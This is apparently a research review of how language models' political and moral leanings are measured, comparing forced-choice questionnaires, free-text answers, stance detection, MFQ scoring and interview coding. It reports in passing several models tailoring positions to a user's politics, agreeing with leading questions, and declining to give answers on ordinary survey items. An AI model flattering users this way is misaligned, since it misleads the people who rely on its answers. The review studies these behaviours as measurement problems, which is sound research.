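| Format | What the prompt adds to the statement | Typical response | How researchers score it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | The four options and an order to pick one | An option label | They read off the label |
| Options without force | The four options | A disclaimer about having no opinions, often with arguments for both sides | They count it as invalid |
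| Free text | A writing task, such as a blog post giving an opinion | A short opinion piece | A second model classifies it as agreeing, disagreeing or neither |

When GPT-3.5 had to pick an option, it agreed with a statement when asked for its "thoughts" and disagreed with the same statement when asked for its "view". Without that requirement, the same version of GPT-3.5 gave a valid answer to only one of the 62 statements.

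### The Political Compass experiment

Röttger and colleagues first reviewed 12 earlier papers that had given the test to language models, and found that 10 used prompts meant to make the model choose. They then tested ten models in January 2024, at a temperature of zero. Without a forced-choice prompt, four of the ten, including both versions of GPT-4, gave no valid answers. The three Llama 2 models gave valid answers between 6.5% and 45.2% of the time, and two Mistral models had the highest rates, at 71.0% and 75.8%.

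The researchers read 100 of the invalid responses. In 95, the model stressed that it could not express an opinion, but it usually still discussed the statement. It gave arguments for both sides in 63 cases and for one side in 22, and refused to answer in only six. The multiple-choice format therefore mostly excluded discussion that researchers could in principle have analyzed.

The team then tried four increasingly forceful instructions. The first was "Only answer with the label", and the second added that the model had to pick one of the four options. The third added that the user would otherwise lose their job, and the fourth that the user's grandmother would die as well. GPT-4 gave few or no valid answers under any of them, while both versions of GPT-3.5 gave at least 80.6% valid answers. The Llama 2 models followed the plain instructions but mostly stopped giving valid answers once the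 prompt mentioned bad consequences. One Mistral model gave 100% valid answers with every forced-choice prompt.

A forced-choice prompt therefore affects which models are compared. A study that relied on the threat of job loss would have dropped GPT-4 and most of Llama 2's answers, and kept the models most willing to follow instructions.

To test rewording, Röttger and colleagues kept the job-loss prompt and varied only the opening question, in ten versions with the same meaning. They tested the two models that had given the most valid answers. Across the versions, Mistral 7B switched between agreeing and disagreeing on 14 of the 62 statements, and GPT-3.5 did so on 23. Both models stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the compass throughout, but each model's two most distant positions were further apart than the positions the website gave Joe Biden and Donald Trump in 2020.

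In the free-text experiment, the same two models wrote opinion pieces, blog posts and similar texts about each statement, again in ten versions. GPT-4 classified the texts, and its labels matched those of human readers in 199 of 200 cases. GPT-3.5 mostly agreed with 19 statements in the multiple-choice format but mostly disagreed with them in free text. Mistral did the same on 23 statements. Neither model moved from disagreement to agreement on any statement. GPT-3.5's free texts still contradicted each other between versions on 13 statements, and Mistral's did on 10.

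Röttger and colleagues report that most of these changes moved the models to the right on economic questions and toward the libertarian end on social ones. But every change went from agreement to disagreement, which suggests a simpler cause. A model that tends to agree when it picks a label, or to disagree when it writes an essay, would produce the same pattern whatever its politics. The apparent shift in ideology would then depend on which quiz statements happen to express left-wing or authoritarian views.

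The free-text prompts removed the answer options but still told the models to take a clear stance by agreeing or disagreeing. The experiment therefore doesn't show how often the models would have taken a side without being told to.

### What carries over to moral questionnaires

These models are now old, and refusal rates have changed. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) used the instruction "Only give one choice" with newer open models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 and Aya families, and between 0.3% and 1.8% of their English answers were unusable. But some recent models still refuse. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) asked nine leading models to vote yes or no on Swiss referendums and excluded Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro from the main analysis because it refused 98% of the time.

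The Political Compass Test is a political quiz with little published documentation, so its percentages don't apply directly to the MFQ. But the two have similar formats and some similar content. The quiz includes the statement "all authority should be questioned", and the MFQ has one about children needing to learn respect for authority. A forced answer may matter more on the MFQ, where moving one answer from 1 to 4 raises the foundation score by half a point.

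Moral questions also provide some direct evidence. In Huang's experiment with moral dilemmas, the software flagged 121 responses from Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as refusals. In 118 of them, the model discussed the dilemma but declined to give a numerical rating, and 81 of those concerned assisted suicide. The half of the MFQ on how relevant a consideration is may cause fewer refusals, since a model can rate something as relevant without taking a side.

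### Scoring free text by stance detection

If the model answers in free text, researchers have to turn the text into a number. They can do this with stance detection, in which a program labels each answer according to whether it supports or opposes the statement. *Only a Little to the Left* (Faulborn, Sen and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to 88,110 answers from 11 models. The 89 statements came from the Political Compass Test and the World Values Survey, a long-running academic survey of social and political attitudes. Each statement appeared in its original form, in a paraphrase and in a version with the opposite political meaning. Nine of the ten prompts let the model answer in its own words, and the tenth asked for a number from 1 to 5.

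The first program they tried, a general-purpose classifier, did badly, so they labeled 1,320 answers by hand as agree, disagree, neutral or unrelated and trained the program further on these. On a separate set of answers, it then reached an F1 score of 0.93, where 1 is perfect, but only after they discarded the labels it had assigned with less than 90% confidence, about a third of the data. Hedged answers are probably harder to classify than clear ones. If so, the procedure removes some of the ambivalence that free text was supposed to preserve.

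The score itself does take neutral answers into account. For statements from one side of politics, let A be the number of answers that agree, D the number that disagree and N the number that are neutral. Then

bias = (A − D) / (A + D + N)

and the total is the bias toward right-wing statements minus the bias toward left-wing ones, divided by two. It runs from −1 (left) to 1 (right).

Suppose a model gives 50 agreeing, 10 disagreeing and 40 neutral answers to left-wing statements, and 20, 40 and 40 to right-wing ones. The two biases are 0.4 and −0.2, and the total is −0.3. If the researcher leaves out the neutral answers, the biases become 0.67 and −0.33, and the total becomes −0.5. The model looks more left-wing although its answers have not changed. A forced-choice prompt would have the same effect if the model kept the same ratio of agreement to disagreement for each set of statements.

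Faulborn and colleagues found that no model clearly leaned right, that instruction-tuned models were further left than their base versions, and that GPT-4 was close to the center. Asking for a number from 1 to 5 shifted the results more than rewording the free-text prompts did. The shifts had no consistent direction, so the number did not reliably summarize what a model would have written.

The choice of statements mattered too. GPT-3.5 agreed with a statement from the Political Compass Test that people who can work but refuse to should not expect society's support, and with one from the World Values Survey that the government should do more to provide for everyone. Researchers therefore also need reversed statements when models answer in free text.

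### Refusals and middle options

A refusal can be informative, so Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025) measured refusals separately in *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?*. They wrote 105 statements about American social and economic politics and collected 105 free-text responses to each from every model. Another model sorted the responses into four levels of agreement and a fifth category, "prefer not to answer". The fifth category held 92.55% of the responses from ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) and 55.02% of those from a small Llama 3.2 model. For versions that the team had trained on liberal or conservative texts, the share was only 0.42% to 12.56%.

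They scored the results in two stages using item response theory, a family of statistical models that estimate properties of the respondent and of the items together. The first stage models the probability that a response avoids taking a position:

P(avoid) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(θ − β)))

Here θ is the model's tendency to avoid political positions, β is the level of θ above which avoidance is more likely than not, and α is how sharply the item separates avoidant models from the rest. If θ equals β, the probability of avoidance is 50%. If θ is one unit higher than β and α is 2, it is 88%. The second stage places only the remaining answers on a left–right scale.

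Wachter and colleagues concluded that standard models are less ideological than earlier studies had suggested, but their figures support the narrower claim that ChatGPT rarely took a position. Its left–right score is based on roughly 820 of about 11,000 responses, and those 820 are probably not typical of the rest.

They also argue that a middle option is no substitute for an option to decline. Research on people shows that a middle answer is often ambiguous. "Neutral" may express indifference, mixed feelings or reluctance to say, and a score of 2.5 on the MFQ would not distinguish between them.

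Researchers sometimes create such middle answers themselves. When Barmettler gave models a Swiss policy questionnaire scored from 0 to 100, he entered 50 for any response that his program could not read. His main result held when he tried other values, but not every result will. If a model answers three care items with 5 and refuses the other three, its care score is 5.0 when the researcher ignores the refusals and 3.75 when the researcher replaces them with the midpoint.

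*People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) instead let models answer in any format, then used a set of rules to match their free-text answers to the survey scale. It compared the models only on questions that all of them had answered. This treats the models equally, but a single cautious model can cause a question to be dropped for all of them, and the dropped questions are likely to be controversial.

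An average near the midpoint can also come from very different behavior. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, notes that three systems could all average 5 on a ten-point abortion scale. One refuses every question and is scored at the midpoint by default, one gives everybody the same balanced answer, and one agrees with liberal and conservative users alike. In 7,500 conversations with six current systems, Timoneda recorded whether the system took a position separately from what the position was. On abortion, GPT-5.5 took positions and adapted them to the user, while Google's Gemma 4 declined to take one with any user. Claude Opus 4.8 took a position with strongly conservative users 35% of the time and with almost nobody else.

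Refusal rates from different studies are hard to compare because researchers define refusal differently. Timoneda counts an answer as a refusal if it presents both sides without choosing. Röttger and colleagues put such answers in a separate category, which was ten times as large as their refusal category.

### The Norwegian MFQ study

Even a complete set of valid answers may have little to do with the questions. Andersen and Dichas (2026), in *Steering LLMs' Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30*, gave a Norwegian version of the MFQ to six fairly small open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They compared the models' answers with those of 1,282 people from a Norwegian web panel. This version scores each answer from 1 to 6, so the total for each foundation runs from 6 to 36.

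Asking for a number didn't work well. One Norwegian model wrote prose, and the smallest Qwen model mostly repeated one digit. Andersen and Dichas therefore looked at the probabilities of the six digits as the next token, rescaled them to sum to one, and took the weighted average:

score = Σ k × pₖ

where pₖ is the rescaled probability of the digit k. This is an extreme form of forced choice, because the model has no way to refuse. If it gives 98% of its probability to words that would begin a refusal and 1% each to "3" and "4", its score is 3.5. A model that is simply torn between 3 and 4 gets the same score.

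Andersen and Dichas used the MFQ's two control items, which have obvious answers, to check whether the models were responding to the content. A respondent passed by rating the first item at 3 or below and the second at 4 or above. The human pass rate was 92.2%, so each model had to pass with at least that probability. Gemma 4, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-8B met this standard, while two Norwegian models and Qwen2.5-1.5B did not. When the researchers reversed the numbering of the scale, Qwen3-8B's probability of passing fell from 99% to about 30%, which suggests that it was responding to the digits more than to their labels.

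The three models that failed had flat profiles close to the human average on every foundation. The measure of closeness was the squared Mahalanobis distance,

d² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

where x is the model's profile, μ is the average human profile, and Σ describes how much people vary on each foundation and how the foundations vary together. Averaged over the people in the sample, d² is about 5, the number of foundations. A lower value means that a profile is closer to the average than a typical person's is.

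An invented respondent who answers 4 to every item shows how little this requires. The last column for this respondent follows from the means, standard deviations and correlations that Andersen and Dichas published:

| Respondent | Care | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority | Purity | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average Norwegian | 26.7 | 27.0 | 21.6 | 22.0 | 20.0 | 0 |
| Answers 4 to everything | 24 | 24 | 24 | 24 | 24 | 2.0 |
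| Gemma 4, usual scale order | 34.7 | 34.7 | 24.2 | 22.1 | 24.7 | 5.4 |

The respondent who ignores the questions and always answers 4 looks more human than Gemma 4, which passed the attention check. The control items distinguish the two, because answering 4 to both fails the first. Gemma 4 also ranked care and fairness above the other three foundations, as the Norwegians did, while a flat profile has no ranking.

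Andersen and Dichas then added a persona prompt describing an adult Norwegian survey respondent. Gemma 4's d², averaged over both scale orders, fell from 3.65 to 2.05, and Qwen3-14B's fell from 6.26 to 2.37. Qwen3-8B's probability of passing the attention check with the reversed scale rose from about 30% to about 98%, but the other three models still failed.

The researchers emphasize that the persona contained no information about how Norwegians had scored, but it did describe someone with a moderate moral outlook who answers honestly and attentively. Moderation alone can bring d² down to about 2, as the invented respondent shows, so the lower distances are weak evidence that the models had reproduced Norwegian morality. The change in Qwen3-8B is more informative, because the model went from failing to passing on the same questionnaire. Whether its answers reflected the content of the items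 therefore depended on the role assigned in the prompt.

### Whether forcing reveals a leaning or creates one

Researchers have practical reasons for forcing models to choose. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the Political Compass Test as a consistent and manageable basis for comparing many models, while accepting that it loses the detail of open answers. In a pilot for *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (2025), a study of altruism, models could choose a selfish, balanced or generous action. Every model chose the balanced one every time. The researchers removed that option because identical scores can't show differences between models.

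A stronger argument is that neutral answers may hide a leaning that matters when the model is used. Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *To Compare, or Not to Compare*, tested this with five benchmarks of social bias, in which ten open models chose between, for example, a man and a woman. They then added the option "Prefer not to answer" and measured how unevenly the remaining answers were split between the two groups. They concluded that the option made only a marginal difference, and that models that often abstain can still be strongly biased when they do answer.

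Their results for gender are more mixed than this suggests. The gap changed by at least five percentage points in 23 of the 50 model-benchmark combinations. It was most stable on a benchmark where the models used the neutral option less than 20% of the time, so few answers had dropped out. It shrank for nine of the ten models on another benchmark, where the models used the neutral option at least 80% of the time. The clearest support for a hidden leaning comes from a test in which models guessed whether a man or a woman had made a toxic statement. OSS-120B declined in 48% of cases, and the gap in its other answers grew from 84.8 to 99.8 points.

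*Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) offers evidence for the opposite view. Mazeika and colleagues had used forced choices between two options and reported that GPT-4o valued human lives differently depending on nationality. In the new experiment, GPT-4o was asked whether it would rather save a person from one country or another, for every pair among 11 countries. On a five-point scale it chose "no preference" every time, so all the countries scored exactly 0.50. On a four-point scale without that option, some countries scored higher than others.

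The researchers consider the ranking a product of the question format. Position bias can't fully explain it, since they asked about each pair in both orders. The model may have a weak tendency that affects its answer only when nothing else does, much as a person choosing between two identical cups might usually take the one on the right. Whether this tendency counts as a value depends on what the researcher wants to predict. It could matter in a system that has to rank people and can't abstain, but it is poor evidence of how the same model would respond in a conversation where it can decline to choose.

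Firm answers to forced-choice questions don't show that a model would take a side if it could stay neutral, either. According to *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), newer and larger models such as GPT-5.1 mostly assign a probability near 0 or 1 to one of the two actions in a moral dilemma, whereas older ones such as Llama 2 7B more often gave intermediate probabilities. The paper suggests that training on human preferences has penalized noncommittal answers. GPT-4o's unanimous "no preference" answers show that a model can choose neutrality just as consistently when that option is available.

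The number of options can also change which values a model appears to hold. In *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026), both people and models chose actions associated with different values when they had four options instead of two. When giving advice, for example, both moved toward wisdom and away from respect, and the models moved away from freedom much more sharply than the people did. Findings on the general direction of format effects are inconsistent. *GYROval* cites one study in which models' leanings nearly disappeared after a correction for order and label effects, and another in which cultural leanings became stronger when models could answer freely.

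In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models which of two values, such as truthfulness or privacy, mattered more. They compared the resulting ranking of 16 values with the choices that the models made in 3,000 dilemmas. When the models could also answer "equal preference" or "depends" to the abstract questions, they did so between 48.2% and 100% of the time. Rankings based on the remaining answers better predicted the models' forced choices in the dilemmas. For Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7.

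This fits the idea that forced answers mix real priorities with near-random picks, and that a neutral option filters out the random ones. But when the researchers allowed neutral answers in the dilemmas too, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models, because too few definite choices remained. The same problem limits the abstract rankings. Sixteen values form 120 pairs, so a model that is neutral on 90% of them leaves only 12 comparisons for ranking all 16.

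## How interviews produce a moral profile and how it compares with questionnaire scores

When a model answers a survey statement in free text, the researcher has only that answer to work with, whereas an interviewer can ask what the model meant. If the model writes that loyalty matters in most cases, the interviewer can ask about the other cases. If it lists arguments for both sides, the interviewer can ask it to decide.

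Psychologists were scoring moral interviews long before the MFQ existed. In Lawrence Kohlberg's Moral Judgment Interview of 1963, people respond to dilemmas and justify their decisions. In one dilemma, a man named Heinz could save his wife's life by stealing a drug he can't afford. The scorer assigns the person's reasoning to one of six stages of moral development, from avoiding punishment up to universal principles. *Are Rules Meant to be Broken?* (2025) explains that James Rest's later Defining Issues Test draws on similar theory but is multiple-choice, with respondents ranking ready-made considerations by importance. They only have to recognize a reason, whereas interviewees have to come up with their own. An interview with a language model differs from the MFQ in the same way.

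### From the first question to the scores

In a semi-structured interview, the interviewer asks a fixed set of core questions and adds short follow-ups where needed. *AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering* (2026) describes two guides for such interviews, written for an AI system that interviewed people. The system had to ask for concrete experiences and examples, avoid leading participants toward particular answers, and announce the final question. It then wrote a summary based only on what the participant had said.

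An interview with a language model can follow the same plan. The opening question is broad and doesn't mention any moral foundation, for example "What do you consider when you decide whether an action is wrong?" If the model brings up authority without being prompted, the researcher learns more than if the question had mentioned it. The researcher then asks for a reason, an example or an exception. After that, the researcher challenges the model by offering a counterargument, or by describing a case where two principles conflict and asking it to choose between them. The researcher saves the whole transcript, including the questions, disclaimers and refusals.

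The transcript then has to be coded. The coders, who may be people or language models, work from a codebook that defines each value. They divide the transcript into passages and label each passage with the values it expresses. To check the labels, researchers can have several coders work on the same transcript and calculate Krippendorff's alpha, which is a different measure from Cronbach's alpha:

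α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Here Dₒ is the disagreement among the coders, and Dₑ is the disagreement that random labeling would produce. Alpha is 1 when the coders agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than chance would predict.

Finally, the researcher turns the labels into scores. Simple counts give talkative models higher scores, so the researcher can divide the count for each value by the total. The scores then add up to 100%, unlike MFQ scores. On the MFQ, a respondent who cares a lot about all five foundations can score 5 on each, and one who cares little about any of them can score 1 on each. If each respondent mentions all five foundations equally often in an interview, both get 20% for every foundation.

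### One MFQ item and a short interview about it

One MFQ statement says that respect for authority is something all children need to learn. *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (2025) has models rate such statements from 0 to 5 and then give their reasoning. If a model answered 4 and added that schools depend on respect, only the 4 would count toward its MFQ score.

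An interviewer might get these answers from the same model:

| Stage | Topic of the question | Model's answer in brief | Coder's note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening | What children should learn about authority | To respect parents and teachers, who keep them safe | Supports authority, for the sake of care |
| Probe | When a child should disobey | Whenever an order would hurt or humiliate someone | Care overrides authority |
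| Challenge | Whether a school can work if pupils judge every order | Yes, if teachers earn obedience by protecting pupils | Care overrides authority |

If the codebook defines the authority score as the weight authority has when it conflicts with other concerns, the coder might give a 2. If the model's other five authority answers on the MFQ add up to 11, its average authority score is 2.5 with the questionnaire answer and 2.17 with the interview score instead.

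Neither score is a mistake, because they measure different things. The MFQ item is about whether children should learn respect, and the model agrees that they should. The interview score reflects how the model responds when respect and care conflict. A codebook that gave credit for every favorable mention of authority might have produced a 4 from the same transcript. A gap between interview and questionnaire scores is therefore a method effect only if both measure the same construct.

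### Direct comparisons

A researcher could measure how far the two methods disagree by giving the same models the MFQ and an interview about the same foundations, repeating both several times, and having coders score the transcripts without knowing the MFQ results. Such studies seem to be rare. The main instruments that Ye and colleagues list for applying moral foundations theory to models are the two versions of the MFQ, the vignettes, and the Moral Foundations Dictionary, a list of words associated with each foundation.

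Research on models that play fictional characters uses both methods to measure personality. *Rethinking Role-Playing Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes self-report, in which the model picks an option on a scale, from interviews, in which the researcher rewrites each scale item as an open question and another model scores the answer. *Identity-Driven Hierarchical Role-Playing Agents* (2024) turned to free answers because the characters' ratings often didn't match their explanations. After three rounds of interaction, ChatGPT chose the scale option that best fitted each answer, repeating the scoring five times. *Crafting Customisable Characters with LLMs* (2024) also uses interviews, citing earlier evidence that self-report can conflict with a character's personality.

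This is a reason to expect disagreement on moral questions too, but it doesn't show how large it would be. The mismatch also doesn't show that the explanation is right and the rating wrong. Researchers can check both against a fictional character's description, but a general-purpose model has no such description of its moral views.

### Eight models asked about their principles

Neuman, Coleman and Shah (2025) came closer to a moral interview in *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models*, although they did not give the models a questionnaire such as the MFQ. They asked models from eight companies seven questions. The first were open questions about how the model processes moral issues, what its ethical logic and guidelines are, and where its ethical training comes from. For the last three, which supplied the categories, the models had to rank the five moral foundations by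 importance, estimate what share of their difficult moral decisions fell into each of Kohlberg's stages, and arrange 15 ethical concepts along three dimensions.

The models then responded to five dilemmas. They answered both the lever and footbridge versions of the trolley problem and judged whether the theft in the Heinz dilemma was justified. In the lifeboat dilemma, the model had to leave behind one of nine people. In the ultimatum game, it had to divide $100 with a player who could reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. In the prisoner's dilemma, it could cooperate or defect. When a model only analyzed the problem, the researchers pressed it for a clear choice and recorded a refusal only if it still declined.

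The rankings were very similar. All eight models put purity last, and seven put care first. Their choices differed more:

| Model | Ranking of the foundations | Push the person off the footbridge? | Left behind in the lifeboat | Offer in the ultimatum game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Care, fairness, loyalty, authority, purity | No | Grandmother | $30 |
| Sonar-Reasoning-Pro (Perplexity) | Same as GPT-5 | No | Artist | $30 |
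| Mistral Medium 3.1 | Same as GPT-5 | Declined to choose | Grandmother | $40 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | Same as GPT-5 | No | Artist | $40 |
| Grok 4 | Same as GPT-5 | No | Grandmother | $50 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Authority above loyalty | No | Artist | $25 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Authority above loyalty | No | Sailor | $45 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Fairness above care | Yes | Artist | $57 |

The agreement on the rankings may be partly an order effect. Five models ranked care first, followed by fairness, loyalty, authority and purity, which is also the order in which Neuman and colleagues list the definitions used in their prompts. Shuffling the definitions would have shown whether the models were partly repeating the list. Three models gave a different order, so repetition can't fully explain the rankings.

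A ranking also leaves out the distances between the foundations. A model with MFQ scores of 5.0, 4.9, 4.8, 4.7 and 4.6 would give the same ranking as one with 5, 4, 2, 1 and 0, although researchers would describe the first profile as conservative and the second as liberal. Neuman and colleagues write that the rankings resemble a liberal profile, but note that the models justified them in universal rather than partisan terms. The models also described loyalty, authority and purity as valuable within limits set by harm and fairness. It is unknown how they would have rated the matching MFQ items.

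The five models with identical rankings still disagreed about the lifeboat, and their offers in the ultimatum game ranged from $30 to $50. A model's ranking therefore does little to predict how it will weigh the details of a case. The models agreed more on the other dilemmas. Seven would pull the trolley lever, all eight considered Heinz's theft justified, and seven ended up defecting in the prisoner's dilemma. The researchers point out that the Heinz story strongly favors Heinz, since the druggist overcharges and Heinz has tried every legal way to get the drug.

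The reasons a model gives matter as well as its choices. Gemini made the most generous offer in the ultimatum game, but it said it wanted to maximize the chance that the other player would accept. Grok offered an equal split and justified it by fairness. Scoring fairness by the size of the offer would rank Gemini above Grok, while scoring it by the stated reasons would reverse the order.

When asked about Kohlberg's stages, the models placed most of their own reasoning in the top two and spread human reasoning more widely. Neuman and colleagues treat this as a finding about how models present themselves, since models do not pass through developmental stages. They do not claim that the models have stable personalities, and they recommend repeating the questions in new conversations and with small changes to the cases.

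### How the interview affects the answers

In an interview, each answer becomes part of the prompt for the next question. If a model has just written that care comes first, a later choice in favor of care may only continue that earlier answer. A researcher who asks about principles and cases in the same conversation can therefore find stronger agreement between them than separate conversations would have shown. If the cases come first, the model may write principles to fit the choices it has already made.

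This dependence also reduces the amount of information in an interview. Suppose an interviewer asks n questions about one foundation, and the accidental part of each answer has a standard deviation of σ. If these errors correlate at ρ within a conversation, the variance of the average is

σ²/n × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With six questions, a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.5 between errors, the standard error is 0.76, compared with 0.41 if the errors were independent. The six answers contain about as much information as 1.7 independent ones. Interviewing the model again in a new conversation reduces the standard error more than adding questions to the old one.

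Follow-up questions can bias the answers. For example, "Wouldn't you agree that loyalty can excuse a lie?" suggests an answer, unlike the more neutral "Can loyalty ever excuse a lie?" Huang's experiments with moral dilemmas showed that some models tend to agree with whatever the question suggests. This tendency can distort an interview more than a questionnaire, because the statement the model agreed to stays in the conversation and can influence later answers. One way to check for this is to interview the model again with the opposite suggestion.

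Models may also adapt to the interviewer's opinions. Neuman and colleagues found that models usually defended their choices when challenged. Meta's model switched from cooperating to defecting in the prisoner's dilemma, but it had misread the payoffs, and the researchers count the switch as correcting an error. In Timoneda's experiment, however, GPT-5.5's position on abortion depended on the user's politics. These results are compatible, because a model may defend an answer it has already given and still adapt its first answer to what it knows about the user. Challenging a finished answer tests only whether the model defends it.

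Pressing a model for a choice brings back the problem of forced answers. Mistral's model declined to choose in both trolley cases and in the prisoner's dilemma, but chose in the Heinz and lifeboat dilemmas. A profile based only on its choices would leave out the trolley problem, so the results must also include refusals, as Neuman and colleagues' published tables do.

### Two ways of turning free text into a profile

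Even with a good transcript, the profile depends on how researchers code the answers. The next two studies coded written answers to dilemmas rather than interview transcripts, but a researcher could apply either method to one.

*Mapping Moral Reasoning in LLMs* (Mahajan, 2025) used a fully automatic method. Three open models, QwQ, DeepSeek-R1 32B and Gemma 3 27B, responded ten times to each of three dilemmas, giving 90 responses. The dilemmas concerned disclosing someone's contagious disease to protect the public, reporting safety violations inside a company, and admitting bias in an AI hiring system.

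The program scores each response on eleven ethical frameworks, including consequentialism (judging acts by their outcomes), deontology (judging them by duties and rules) and care ethics. Each framework has two scores. For the first, the program represents every sentence of the response as a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, and compares it with three to five model sentences that express the framework. For the second, it counts keywords associated with the framework. The combined score for framework i is

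vᵢ = sᵢ + ω × dᵢ

where sᵢ is the similarity score, dᵢ is the keyword score and ω is the weight of the keywords, which Mahajan set to 0.4. The program then divides each result by the sum of all eleven, so that the profile adds up to 1.

An invented example with only three frameworks shows how much the weight can matter:

| Framework | Similarity score | Keyword score | Profile with ω = 0 | Profile with ω = 0.4 |
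|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consequentialism | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| Deontology | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.30 | 0.44 |
| Care ethics | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.17 |

The response is mainly consequentialist without the keywords and mainly deontological with them. A model could cause this difference by mentioning "duty" and "rights" several times while explaining why the outcome matters more.

Mahajan grouped the 90 responses into three styles, which he calls rule-based, balanced and pragmatic, and then repeated the analysis without the keywords. The adjusted Rand index between the two groupings was 0.475, on a scale where 1 means identical and about 0 means unrelated. Mahajan concludes that the styles persist, but many responses changed groups because of one coding decision. The test compares two versions of the same program, so it can't show whether human readers would recognize the styles.

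The models' ethical profiles were spread about equally widely across frameworks. Their average entropies ranged from 2.80 to 2.83 bits, a difference that was not statistically significant. An even spread over the eleven frameworks would give 3.46 bits. The models differed most clearly in the form of their arguments. QwQ averaged 18.1 reasoning steps per response, DeepSeek 10.3 and Gemma 6.4. Some of what looks like a moral style may therefore be a difference in how much a model writes.

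*Measuring Human and AI Values Based on Generative Psychometrics* (2024) presents a method meant to avoid the problem of relying on keywords. A language model extracts short statements, called perceptions, from the text. Each one counts as supporting or opposing a value, much like agreeing or disagreeing with a questionnaire item. A sentence that mentions duty only to reject it would then count against duty.

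### A taxonomy of 60 values

Mahajan's program can only find the eleven frameworks he gave it. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026) instead derived their categories from the texts. They took 1,618 dilemmas from the Reddit forum r/AmItheAsshole, along with users' verdicts and reasons, and asked ten models to judge the same dilemmas and give reasons. Because models often side with whoever tells the story, GPT-4o-mini first rewrote the posts without the forum's usual framing.

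An existing value-extraction model found 3,783 different value expressions in the reasons. Many were too specific to compare, such as "emotional well-being of your brother". The team used a computer to group expressions with similar meanings into 73 clusters. These overlapped heavily, with a silhouette score of 0.09 on a scale where 1 means clearly separate clusters. GPT-4o-mini then named the clusters and moved expressions that didn't fit. Five people reviewed the result, merged overlapping categories and removed incoherent entries. Four of the five arrived at the same 60 values.

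Models and people mentioned many of the same values most often, but in very different proportions:

| Value | Share of models' value mentions | Share of people's value mentions |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 22.3% | 5.5% |
| Care | 12.7% | 3.9% |
| Well-being | 10.9% | 2.2% |
| Respect | 7.8% | 4.2% |
| Compassion | 6.6% | 4.5% |
| Ten most frequent values together | 81.6% | 35.2% |

Autonomy, the models' most frequent value, is not one of the five foundations, so the MFQ has no score for it. A questionnaire can only measure the concerns it includes. Loyalty and purity, however, are missing from the models' top ten values, possibly because few of the dilemmas involve them. The MFQ has six items on each foundation, whether or not the respondent would have brought it up.

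The ranking also depends on where the team drew the boundaries between values. Care, well-being and compassion are separate categories in this taxonomy. If combined, they would account for 30.2% of the models' mentions, and autonomy would fall to second place. The low silhouette score suggests that the texts alone don't determine where these boundaries belong.

Russo and colleagues conclude that models rely on a narrower set of values than people do. The comparison supports this for the two groups as a whole, but the human reasons came from many people, about 42 per dilemma in the original data, while the model reasons came from ten models that answered repeatedly. A single person who commented on hundreds of posts might also return to the same few values. The result is therefore better evidence about replacing a crowd of advisers with a few models than about how a model compares with an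 individual.

### How well models code long interviews

Coding a two-hour conversation is harder than coding a paragraph, since speakers often express their values indirectly. In *Can LLMs Capture Expert Uncertainty?*, Kostina, Dikaiakos and colleagues (2026) tested models on 12 interviews with people in China about their hopes, worries and families. Six experts independently identified the most prominent of Schwartz's ten basic values in each transcript, and a majority vote determined the top three. Four open models did the same task with four prompts, reading each transcript either whole or in parts.

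The experts often disagreed, with a Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.389. To set a realistic standard for the models, the researchers compared each expert with the combined judgment of the others. The F1 score here is simply the share of the three values that match:

| Coder | F1 for the top three values | Ranking score (RBO) | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 58.2% | 52.0% | 0.389 between experts |
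| Qwen3 30B | 56.6% | 37.1% | 0.548 between prompts |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 52.1% | 34.7% | 0.540 between prompts |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 50.3% | 30.4% | 0.393 between prompts |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 24.9% | 17.9% | 0.128 between prompts |

Qwen3 identified the three main values about as well as an expert, though it matched only 1.7 of the three on average. The small DeepSeek model did worse than picking three of the ten values at random, which would match 0.9 on average, or 30%. All the models had more trouble putting the values in the right order, which the ranking score measures. With 12 interviews and standard deviations of more than 20 points, the differences between the best three models are uncertain.

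The labels from Qwen3 and Llama agreed more across prompts than the experts' labels agreed with one another, but this consistency did not make the models more accurate. All four models assigned the label "security" far more often than the experts did. Coding interviews with such a model would make every respondent seem concerned with security, and the error would look like a real similarity between respondents. Combining the votes of three models raised the F1 score by 8 to 10 points, but it can't correct an error that all three make.

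*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) has the same limitation. Three models assigned Kohlberg stages to other models' answers to six dilemmas, and the paper reports how far these judges agreed. Their agreement is a useful check on random errors, but if all three rate polished language as advanced moral reasoning, they will agree on the wrong stage.

Human reviewers can disagree about which coding of an interview is better. In *Large Language Models in Thematic Analysis* (2025), four evaluators compared codes written by people with codes written by a model for 24 interview segments, without knowing which were which. One evaluator preferred the model's codes for 20 segments and another for 10. All four made the same choice on five segments.

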